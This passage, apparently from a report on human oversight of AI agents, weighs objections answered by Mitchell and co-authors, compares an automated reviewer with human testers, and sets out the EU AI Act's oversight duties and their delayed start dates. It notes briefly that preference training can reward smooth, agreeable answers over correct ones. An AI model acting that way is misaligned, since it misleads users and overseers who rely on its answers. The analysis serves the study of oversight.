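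Mitchell and her co-authors reply to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and its overseer has to keep track of a plan in progress. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Their reply shows that adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

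Better displays and explanations may solve part of the problem, but explanations can be wrong or create false confidence, and no display can fix a schedule that leaves people exhausted. People with a better display missed just as many wrong answers and felt surer of themselves, which supports the view that better displays alone are not enough.

The third objection is that better-behaved agents will make human oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on users' preferences can reward smooth, agreeable answers over correct ones. This is a fair answer to the claim that agents will need no oversight, but it doesn't settle the narrower claim that software can oversee some actions better than people can. The paper accepts automated checks only for properties that need no judgment, but Anthropic's automated reviewer already makes judgments,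 and it did much better than the testers in the only direct comparison.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
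- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene or stop the system

Organizations that use a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. These rules would cover a company that used an agent to reject job applicants, but normally not a developer whose agent is migrating billing code.

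The duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

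The Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but awareness of a bias doesn't remove it. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Mitchell and her co-authors object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether a person can do it at every decision. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how many errors overseers detect, how well they intervene and whether they can repair the damage, instead of checking only that an approval button exists.
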